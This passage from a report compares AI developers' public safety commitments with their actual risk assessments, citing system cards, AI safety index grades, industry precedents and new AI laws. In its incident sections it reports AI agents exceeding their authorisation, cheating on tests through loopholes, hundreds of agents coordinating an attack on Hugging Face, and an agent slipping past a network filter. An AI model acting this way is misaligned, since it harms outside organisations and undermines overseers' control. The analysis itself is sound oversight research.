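Openness also affects the risk-assessment grades because the experts could grade only what they could see. The rank correlation between companies' grades for information sharing and for risk assessment is about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. Some correlation is natural because companies that test more have more to publish, but a secretive company would have failed even if it had tested its models thoroughly. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true.

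Mistral, which came last overall, said that the index's framework isn't suited to its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes open models, which anyone can download and modify, as do the three Chinese companies. Some indicators do fit closed models better. For instance, a bug bounty is less useful when the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. But testing before release is arguably more important for an open model, because the company can't withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

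### From test scores to verdicts

System cards show in more detail how far a company's testing amounts to a risk assessment. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one the following month. Until then, users had no official account of whether xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The company may have tested it privately, but outsiders could not check the tests or object before the release.

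By 2026, five of the nine companies in the index were publishing dangerous-capability results for their flagship models. The table summarises what the Future of Life Institute found in the companies' documents.

| Model | Verdict on biological and chemical risk | Tests of ability to do AI research | Tests of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Below the threshold for novel weapons; uncertain for known ones | Yes | Yes |
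| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | "High", below "Critical" | Yes | None mentioned |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the alert threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | "High" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them | Yes | None mentioned |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | None stated | None mentioned | Deception and sycophancy only |

Four of the companies carried out the evaluation step of a risk assessment, comparing their results with a level of risk they had defined. xAI published Grok 4.1's scores on biology and chemistry questions and compared them with those of other models and people, but it didn't assign the model a level of risk. Grok 4.1 performs about as well as Grok 4, but xAI didn't say whether it considers that acceptable.

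OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 shows how a company can relate a model's test score to human expertise. One test consists of questions about what has gone wrong in 52 laboratory protocols. OpenAI had twelve people with doctorates answer them, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. This comparison doesn't measure the probability that someone will use the model to cause an epidemic.

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 includes judgements that depend less on scores. Nine biologists and two chemists tried to get the model to help with weapons. They found it good at combining published research but weak at new approaches and overconfident about whether its suggestions would work. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons. It said it was hard to be confident about the lower threshold, for known weapons, and kept strong safeguards. ISO recommends stating this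 kind of uncertainty, and a company that only wanted to look safe might have left it out.

Some tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from the next. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in a standard set of hacking problems, so even a much more dangerous successor could score at most four percentage points higher. Anthropic says the latest models have mastered nearly all tests of this type.

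When tests stop being informative, companies rely more on the judgement of senior staff. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research based partly on a measure of how fast its models were improving and partly on the opinion of its Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than on its task-based tests. The officer judged from experience inside the company that the model couldn't replace senior researchers. The officer may be right, and may know more than any test could reveal, but outsiders can't repeat this judgement as they could repeat a test. The result therefore depends more on whether that executive takes the risk seriously.

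The timing of tests is another weakness. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing "only after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI may have kept its promise to assess the model before public release, but its staff had already been using it widely. No other company disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, so others may do the same or worse. Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, so it didn't test exactly the model it released, although it described the changes.

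### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest public example of an assessment changing a developer's plans came in September 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

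OpenAI's decision to give up the release of a finished model is better evidence of its leaders' commitment to safety than anything they have said about pausing. Giving up a release is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. If the leaders had only wanted to appear to care about safety, they could have kept the results private and released the model on time.

But it doesn't show how good the assessment was. OpenAI hasn't published a limit on how often a model may exceed its authority, so outsiders don't know how demanding the test was or how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed it. The company was also under unusual pressure. Two months earlier, its agents had attacked another company and a senator had opened an investigation, so leaders who cared only about their reputation might have made the same decision.

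OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the start-up Gray Swan tested how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes to get a good score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% of the time, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Cheating on a task is different from exceeding one's authority, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI solved the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

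Gray Swan's results also show that a company's risk assessment grade doesn't measure how safe its models are. Google DeepMind has the same C+ as OpenAI, but its model cheated far more often. Google's larger models did best of all on a different test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. The company may have known about the cheating and accepted it in a cheaper model, or it may not have checked for it. It is hard to tell which, because most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests.

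### When agents under test reached outside systems

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had caused harm by breaking into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking abilities. Dangerous-capability evaluations like these are meant to reveal whether a model could cause harm, and they earn developers credit in the index.

In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from each other. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how they would be scored on a test.

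OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. The delay suggests that the company's monitoring, like its isolation of the agents, was inadequate. An assessment that tested each agent alone could easily have missed the danger, because it arose from hundreds of them working together.

The Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Opus 4.7 and two other Anthropic models had reached real organisations because the tests were set up incorrectly. The tests dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

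In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". The breaches don't necessarily contradict that rating, because a model may be following instructions when its testers tell it to attack a target and mistakenly connect it to a real company. The rating covered the model's tendencies but not the way people tested it, which led to the breaches. BP's hazard analyses at Texas City similarly overlooked the trailers.

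OpenAI strengthened its controls after the July attack but still missed another hazard. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other tool-use training and testing of its most capable models.

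These incidents happened at two of the three companies with the highest grade for risk assessment but, as with industrial accidents, that doesn't show that good assessment is useless. OpenAI and Anthropic run more of these tests than most developers, so they have more chances for one to go wrong, and they publish more about what happens. A company that never tests its models for hacking can't have this kind of accident, but its customers may discover what the models can do before it does. The experts based their grades on evidence from before the companies disclosed any of the breaches, so the grades don't reflect how well each company protected others from its own tests.

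## Why does endorsement often stop short of assessment, and what closes the gap?

Executives often endorse AI safety without assessing concrete risks because the endorsement alone can bring them much of the benefit. Customers, regulators and the public hear the endorsement but can rarely check the work behind it. Some executives also lack the staff or methods to assess risks, or fear that a written assessment will be used against them in a lawsuit. Executives seem more likely to follow through when outsiders inspect their work regularly. Several laws now require AI developers to assess risks, but there is little evidence yet that these laws have changed what developers do.

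### Four explanations

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of decoupling in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt many policies because outsiders expect them, and keep those policies apart from daily work to avoid disrupting it. A company under pressure to look responsible needs a policy to show people, and it can often do nothing beyond adopting one.

In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell extended the idea to cases where an organisation carries out a policy faithfully but gets no closer to its purpose. They called this means-ends decoupling. At BP's Texas City refinery, for example, staff filled in the safety form for a trailer without seriously analysing its location.

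Firms can decouple what they endorse from what they do without meaning to deceive anyone. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) argue that decoupling depends on conditions inside a firm as well as on outside pressure. They distinguish firms that fake compliance because outsiders can't see what they do from firms that muddle through because their managers disagree about what outsiders want. In the second kind of firm, the chief executive may believe that someone is assessing the risks.

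A simpler explanation is that leaders mean what they say but lack the capacity to act on it. They may have no money or staff to spare, or nobody may know how to measure the risk.

Fear of lawsuits could also discourage assessment while encouraging endorsement. A company that lists a hazard, estimates it and then leaves it alone gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it. A general statement that safety matters carries no such risk. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company accused of environmental damage can even cite its membership of a voluntary programme as evidence that it wasn't negligent.

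The most optimistic account comes from Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, who in 2013 described corporate promises as "aspirational talk". In their view, when a company announces ideals it hasn't reached, employees and critics can hold it to them, and its practice may catch up.

These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where the gap should be widest | What should narrow it |
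|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Where outsiders want reassurance but can't see the work | Inspection by people who understand the work |
| Lack of capacity | In small firms, and for risks that are hard to measure | Staff, money and better methods |
| Fear of liability | Where courts can easily obtain internal documents | Legal credit or protection for firms that assess |
| Aspirational talk | Soon after the endorsement | Time, and critics who remember the promise |

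### How well each one fits

Capacity explains part of the gap among ordinary businesses. Medium-sized British firms assess their cyber risks more than twice as often as the smallest ones. At Texas City, consultants thought the refinery's manager was strongly committed but short of resources. None of the four explanations quite fits the employers who told EU-OSHA that they already knew the hazards. They may be sincere and able to assess their risks, but convinced that they don't need to.

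The leading AI developers can afford to assess their risks, but they may not have good methods for doing so. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore test a model carefully and still miss a dangerous capability.

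Poor methods don't explain every gap, though. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks, and seven got 0% for involving internal auditors. Banks have had internal auditors for decades, so an AI company could appoint some without any scientific advance.

The liability explanation is plausible but hard to test. Internal emails and test reports were later used against BP and Boeing, and a lawyer who knows those cases might advise a client to write less down. But a company that never looked for a hazard can also lose a lawsuit, and some laws reward companies for assessing their risks. Under the US federal sentencing guidelines, for example, a convicted company can get a lower fine if it had an effective compliance programme, and since 2004 the programme has had to include periodic assessments of the risk of criminal conduct.

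If liability were the main reason, many companies would assess their risks and keep the results private. Several technology companies did tell the World Benchmarking Alliance that they had carried out suitable human rights assessments, without disclosing much about them. But they may just as well have wanted to avoid embarrassment, or had little to disclose.

Practice has been slow to catch up with aspirational talk. AI principles have spread among large technology companies, but comprehensive human rights assessments have not followed. xAI and Google DeepMind closed part of the gap between their commitments and their practice by making the written commitments less specific.

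### Ethics programmes at large American companies

Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999), in *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance*, used a survey and archival data to study whether a leader's commitment or outside pressure produces formal ethics programmes that affect daily work. They distinguished practices that a company can easily keep apart from its business, such as a written code, from practices that it builds into people's jobs, such as considering ethical conduct in promotion decisions.

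Their theory was that outside pressure encourages programmes that are easy to decouple from daily practice, while top managers' commitment can encourage both these and programmes that are harder to decouple. The data generally supported it. An outsider can therefore learn more about a company's daily practice from knowing that its leaders are committed than from knowing that it is under pressure. But committed leaders also produce codes and posters, so an outsider can't tell from a code alone whether a company's leaders are committed or it is only responding to pressure.

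*Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), by the same researchers, reported a related result. Outside factors had more influence on how much a programme included, while management's commitment had more influence on whether it relied on enforcing rules or on promoting shared values.

Ethics programmes aren't risk assessments, and the researchers' measure of commitment covered more than a statement or signature. Still, the results support ranking endorsements by how much they demand of a leader.

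The figures behind this research also show that a company can make someone responsible for ethics who spends little time on it. According to the University of Delaware's *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics*, 98% of the 254 large companies that answered the survey had an ethics code or policy, and 137 had made a single officer responsible for ethics. More than half of those officers spent 10% of their time or less on the subject, about half a day a week. Only 19 spent more than 90%.

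Chief executives weren't much more active. At 46% of the companies, they sent employees only one message about ethics a year. Just over half of the companies had a telephone line for questions and complaints, and a quarter of those lines got at most one call a month for every 10,000 employees. Few calls might mean that employees behave well, or that they don't trust the line or have never heard of it.

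An investor who wants to treat a named risk owner as a sign of assessment should therefore ask how much time the owner spends on the role and whether they can delay a product. The furniture retailer's head of customer service was a useful owner because she had to report back on a particular error within 30 days.

### The Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry offers a larger test, in which researchers could compare companies that made a public commitment with those that didn't. The industry's reputation suffered after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

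In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care to improve its members' safety and environmental performance, and with it their reputation. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies had to work on but let them set their own targets, as frontier safety frameworks do. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. According to King and Lenox, a company could have met this requirement by saving paper in its offices.

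Each chief executive signed an annual assessment of the company's progress, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association hadn't expelled any company for falling short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that federal law required facilities to report, and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. A pound of arsenic, for instance, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would emit in a given year:

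relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A company counted as improving if this figure, averaged over its facilities, fell from one year to the next. This avoids penalising a company for being large or for making products that are dirty to produce.

Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members in both of King and Lenox's main models, for facilities and for companies, after accounting for size, starting emissions and how well known the company was. In a stricter model that compares each company or facility with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that model estimates the programme's effect only from those that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The number of member companies rose only from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996. These results suggest that membership didn't speed up improvement,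 but the evidence that it slowed improvement is weaker.

Companies were also more likely to join if they polluted more than others in their line of business, or if their line of business was dirtier. These companies had the most to gain from looking responsible. An investor in 1990 who used membership as a sign of low emissions would have chosen worse than at random. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may instead have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

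The programme may have helped the industry as a whole. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest the programme might have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it.

Companies seem to have benefited from joining Responsible Care whether or not they improved. Barnett and King found that the programme reduced the harm that trouble at participating companies did to the rest of the industry, as one would expect if it reassured outsiders. This is an important part of the decoupling explanation, because companies have less reason to do the work if they already benefit from promising to do it.

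The study has two limitations as evidence about endorsement and risk assessment. It measured emissions, so a member that completed every hazard study but kept polluting would count as a failure. Companies also had to adopt Responsible Care to belong to the trade association, so many chief executives may have signed up mainly for the association's other services. In that case, their endorsement would be weak evidence of their views on safety.

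### Outside inspection

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. The institute apparently did much to reduce the risk of accidents. The industry was small, and government regulation limited competition between its members. Most importantly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute. The institute twice reported its findings about a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

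Based on this comparison, King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Outsiders have less reason to protect a colleague or harm a competitor, but they need enough information to tell good work from bad. A single comparison can't establish this, because the nuclear power and chemical industries differ in many other ways.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested a similar idea with more data in 2010. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked when a facility's commitment to find and correct its own violations was followed by better compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to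 follow through.

The findings on inspection and threats are compatible because frequent inspection makes it likely that someone will notice a broken promise, while a threat affects why a company makes the promise. A company that signs to escape punishment may lose interest once the danger has passed. By this reasoning, a safety pledge that an AI company makes on its own initiative is better evidence than an identical one made while regulators are investigating it. However, Short and Toffel measured compliance with pollution law, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to voluntary risk assessments.

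A company's own board may be able to play part of the inspector's role. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed large American companies for six years from the late 1980s. Investors wanted managers to return spare cash, and many companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, but some never bought any. Buybacks are convenient for studying decoupling because anyone can count the shares. They found that companies were more likely to fail to carry out their plans when top executives had more power over the board.

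This gives some reason to value the independent board committees promised in the White House accord. But directors need no special knowledge to ask whether a company has bought shares. They would need expert advice from people who don't report to the chief executive to ask whether the company has overlooked a way its model could help someone build a weapon.

### Mandatory emissions reporting

Governments can also require companies to publish information and let others react to it. In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues, which found that these companies then cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

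The comparison with European companies matters because emissions might have fallen anyway, through cheaper renewable energy or a weak economy. The reduction probably came from managers paying attention to a figure that investors and journalists could now read, since the rule didn't require companies to emit less.

However, the 8% describes an outcome and isn't direct evidence about risk assessment. A company could cut its emissions by closing an old plant without studying how climate change might affect its business, or it could assess its climate risks thoroughly and then decide to change nothing.

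It would be harder to get the same effect for AI. Companies can add up their emissions in tonnes, so readers can compare one year with the next, but AI risks have no common unit. A rule requiring each company to "disclose its AI risks" would probably produce many paragraphs like those lawyers already write for annual reports. An advisory committee of the US Securities and Exchange Commission has called American companies' disclosures on AI "uneven and inconsistent".

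Saeri and colleagues therefore propose that every company report on a standard list of AI risks and on others chosen for its sector and its role in developing or using AI. Companies would also have to state which safeguard addresses which risk. This would at least expose gaps, because a bank that reported nothing on fraud would stand out among other banks.

They point out that climate reporting, like AI reporting, began with inconsistent formats and language before common standards developed. An international task force issued its influential recommendations on climate reporting in 2017, four years after the British rule. This suggests that governments can require reporting before a full set of standards exists, provided that companies already know how to measure what they must report.

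### What AI laws require

Most AI risk management is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, but a few jurisdictions are turning parts of it into law.

| Law | Who must act | Assessment required | Applies from | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
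| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Mainly developers of AI for uses such as hiring | Identify, estimate and evaluate risks throughout the system's life | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and summaries of assessments | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
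| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish how they manage severe risks; report serious incidents | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

The EU postponed the dates for high-risk systems in a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The Code requires most of what ISO defines as risk assessment. Developers must identify systemic risks, work out how they could lead to harm, estimate their likelihood and severity, and decide whether they are acceptable by criteria set in advance. The assessment must cover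 weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

California leaves more to the company. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. That could matter for companies such as OpenAI, whose staff were already using a model widely before outsiders finished some of the tests. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. But it sets no probability above which such a risk is unacceptable, so developers' thresholds can remain as vague as before.

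California's penalties could even encourage vague frameworks. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as breaking one. A company that promised to test for a particular ability before every release is easy to catch if it skips a test, while one that promised to test "as appropriate" can argue that it judged the test unnecessary. The EU Code reduces this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

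The fines also differ in how much they would burden a company. Under SB 53, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for the leading developers, while the EU's maximum rises with turnover. In both places, damage to a company's reputation or the orders a regulator can give may matter more than the money.

Most companies that use AI have no comparable duty. Saeri and colleagues point out that the disclosure rules in the EU AI Act require notices to individuals and technical documents for regulators, but don't make companies report on the AI risks they face or create. If the furniture retailer sold sofas in the EU, the Act would require that customers be able to tell they were talking to a chatbot, but it wouldn't require anyone to find out how often the chatbot gave them the wrong refund deadline.

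### Early signs of an effect

Some developers have clearly produced new documents because of these laws. Anthropic, for instance, published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. But it already had a detailed policy and was already testing its models, so the law may have changed little at Anthropic beyond the documentation. A legal duty should matter most for developers that did little testing on their own initiative.

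Signing the EU Code has so far been a poor guide to how well a company assesses risk. Mistral signed it and received an F for risk assessment in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, while Meta refused to sign and received a D+. The experts who graded the companies used evidence collected before the EU could enforce the rules, so Mistral may have had little reason to hurry. Mistral may also have given the AI Office material that the experts never saw.

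Comparing the same developers before and after enforcement would be more informative, especially alongside developers too small for the laws to cover. Researchers would need to count specific tests, such as human uplift trials, because counting published frameworks would only show that companies comply with the laws requiring them.

Experience with older laws suggests that legal pressure can spread a practice quickly. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the share of large American businesses with an anonymous telephone line for ethical questions and complaints rose from about half in a 1999 survey to 95% in 2010. The increase came mainly after the federal sentencing guidelines and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required listed companies to give employees a way to raise concerns about accounting. A change in executives' values probably doesn't explain so large an increase in eleven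 years. But the figures only show how many companies had a line, and many of the older lines were rarely used.

### The problem of paper compliance

The usual objection to a legal duty is that companies will comply only on paper. In Bromley and Powell's terms, the law would replace a policy that nobody carries out with an activity that doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, an employer might buy the compulsory workplace assessment every year and never read it.

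American law on chemical accidents is a close precedent for the AI rules. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make companies list the hazardous chemicals they use, develop scenarios for catastrophic accidents, and write and carry out a plan to prevent them. Congress didn't prescribe particular equipment, because the people who run a plant know its dangers better than legislators do. Lawmakers face the same problem with AI, and the EU Code and SB 53 leave each company to work out how its own product could cause a disaster.

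Requiring a company to assess its own risks works only if the company makes a real effort. It knows more than the regulator, so it can leave out an awkward scenario, possibly without anyone noticing. It can also omit one unintentionally, as BP did when its compulsory hazard analyses at Texas City left out overfilling.

Replacing the duty with voluntary promises would hardly solve this. Responsible Care was much like the law Congress passed, but its members showed no sign of improving faster than other companies. A legal duty also leaves a record of what a company should have done. At Texas City, anyone with the power to inspect the refinery could have asked for the overdue study of the relief valves years before the explosion.
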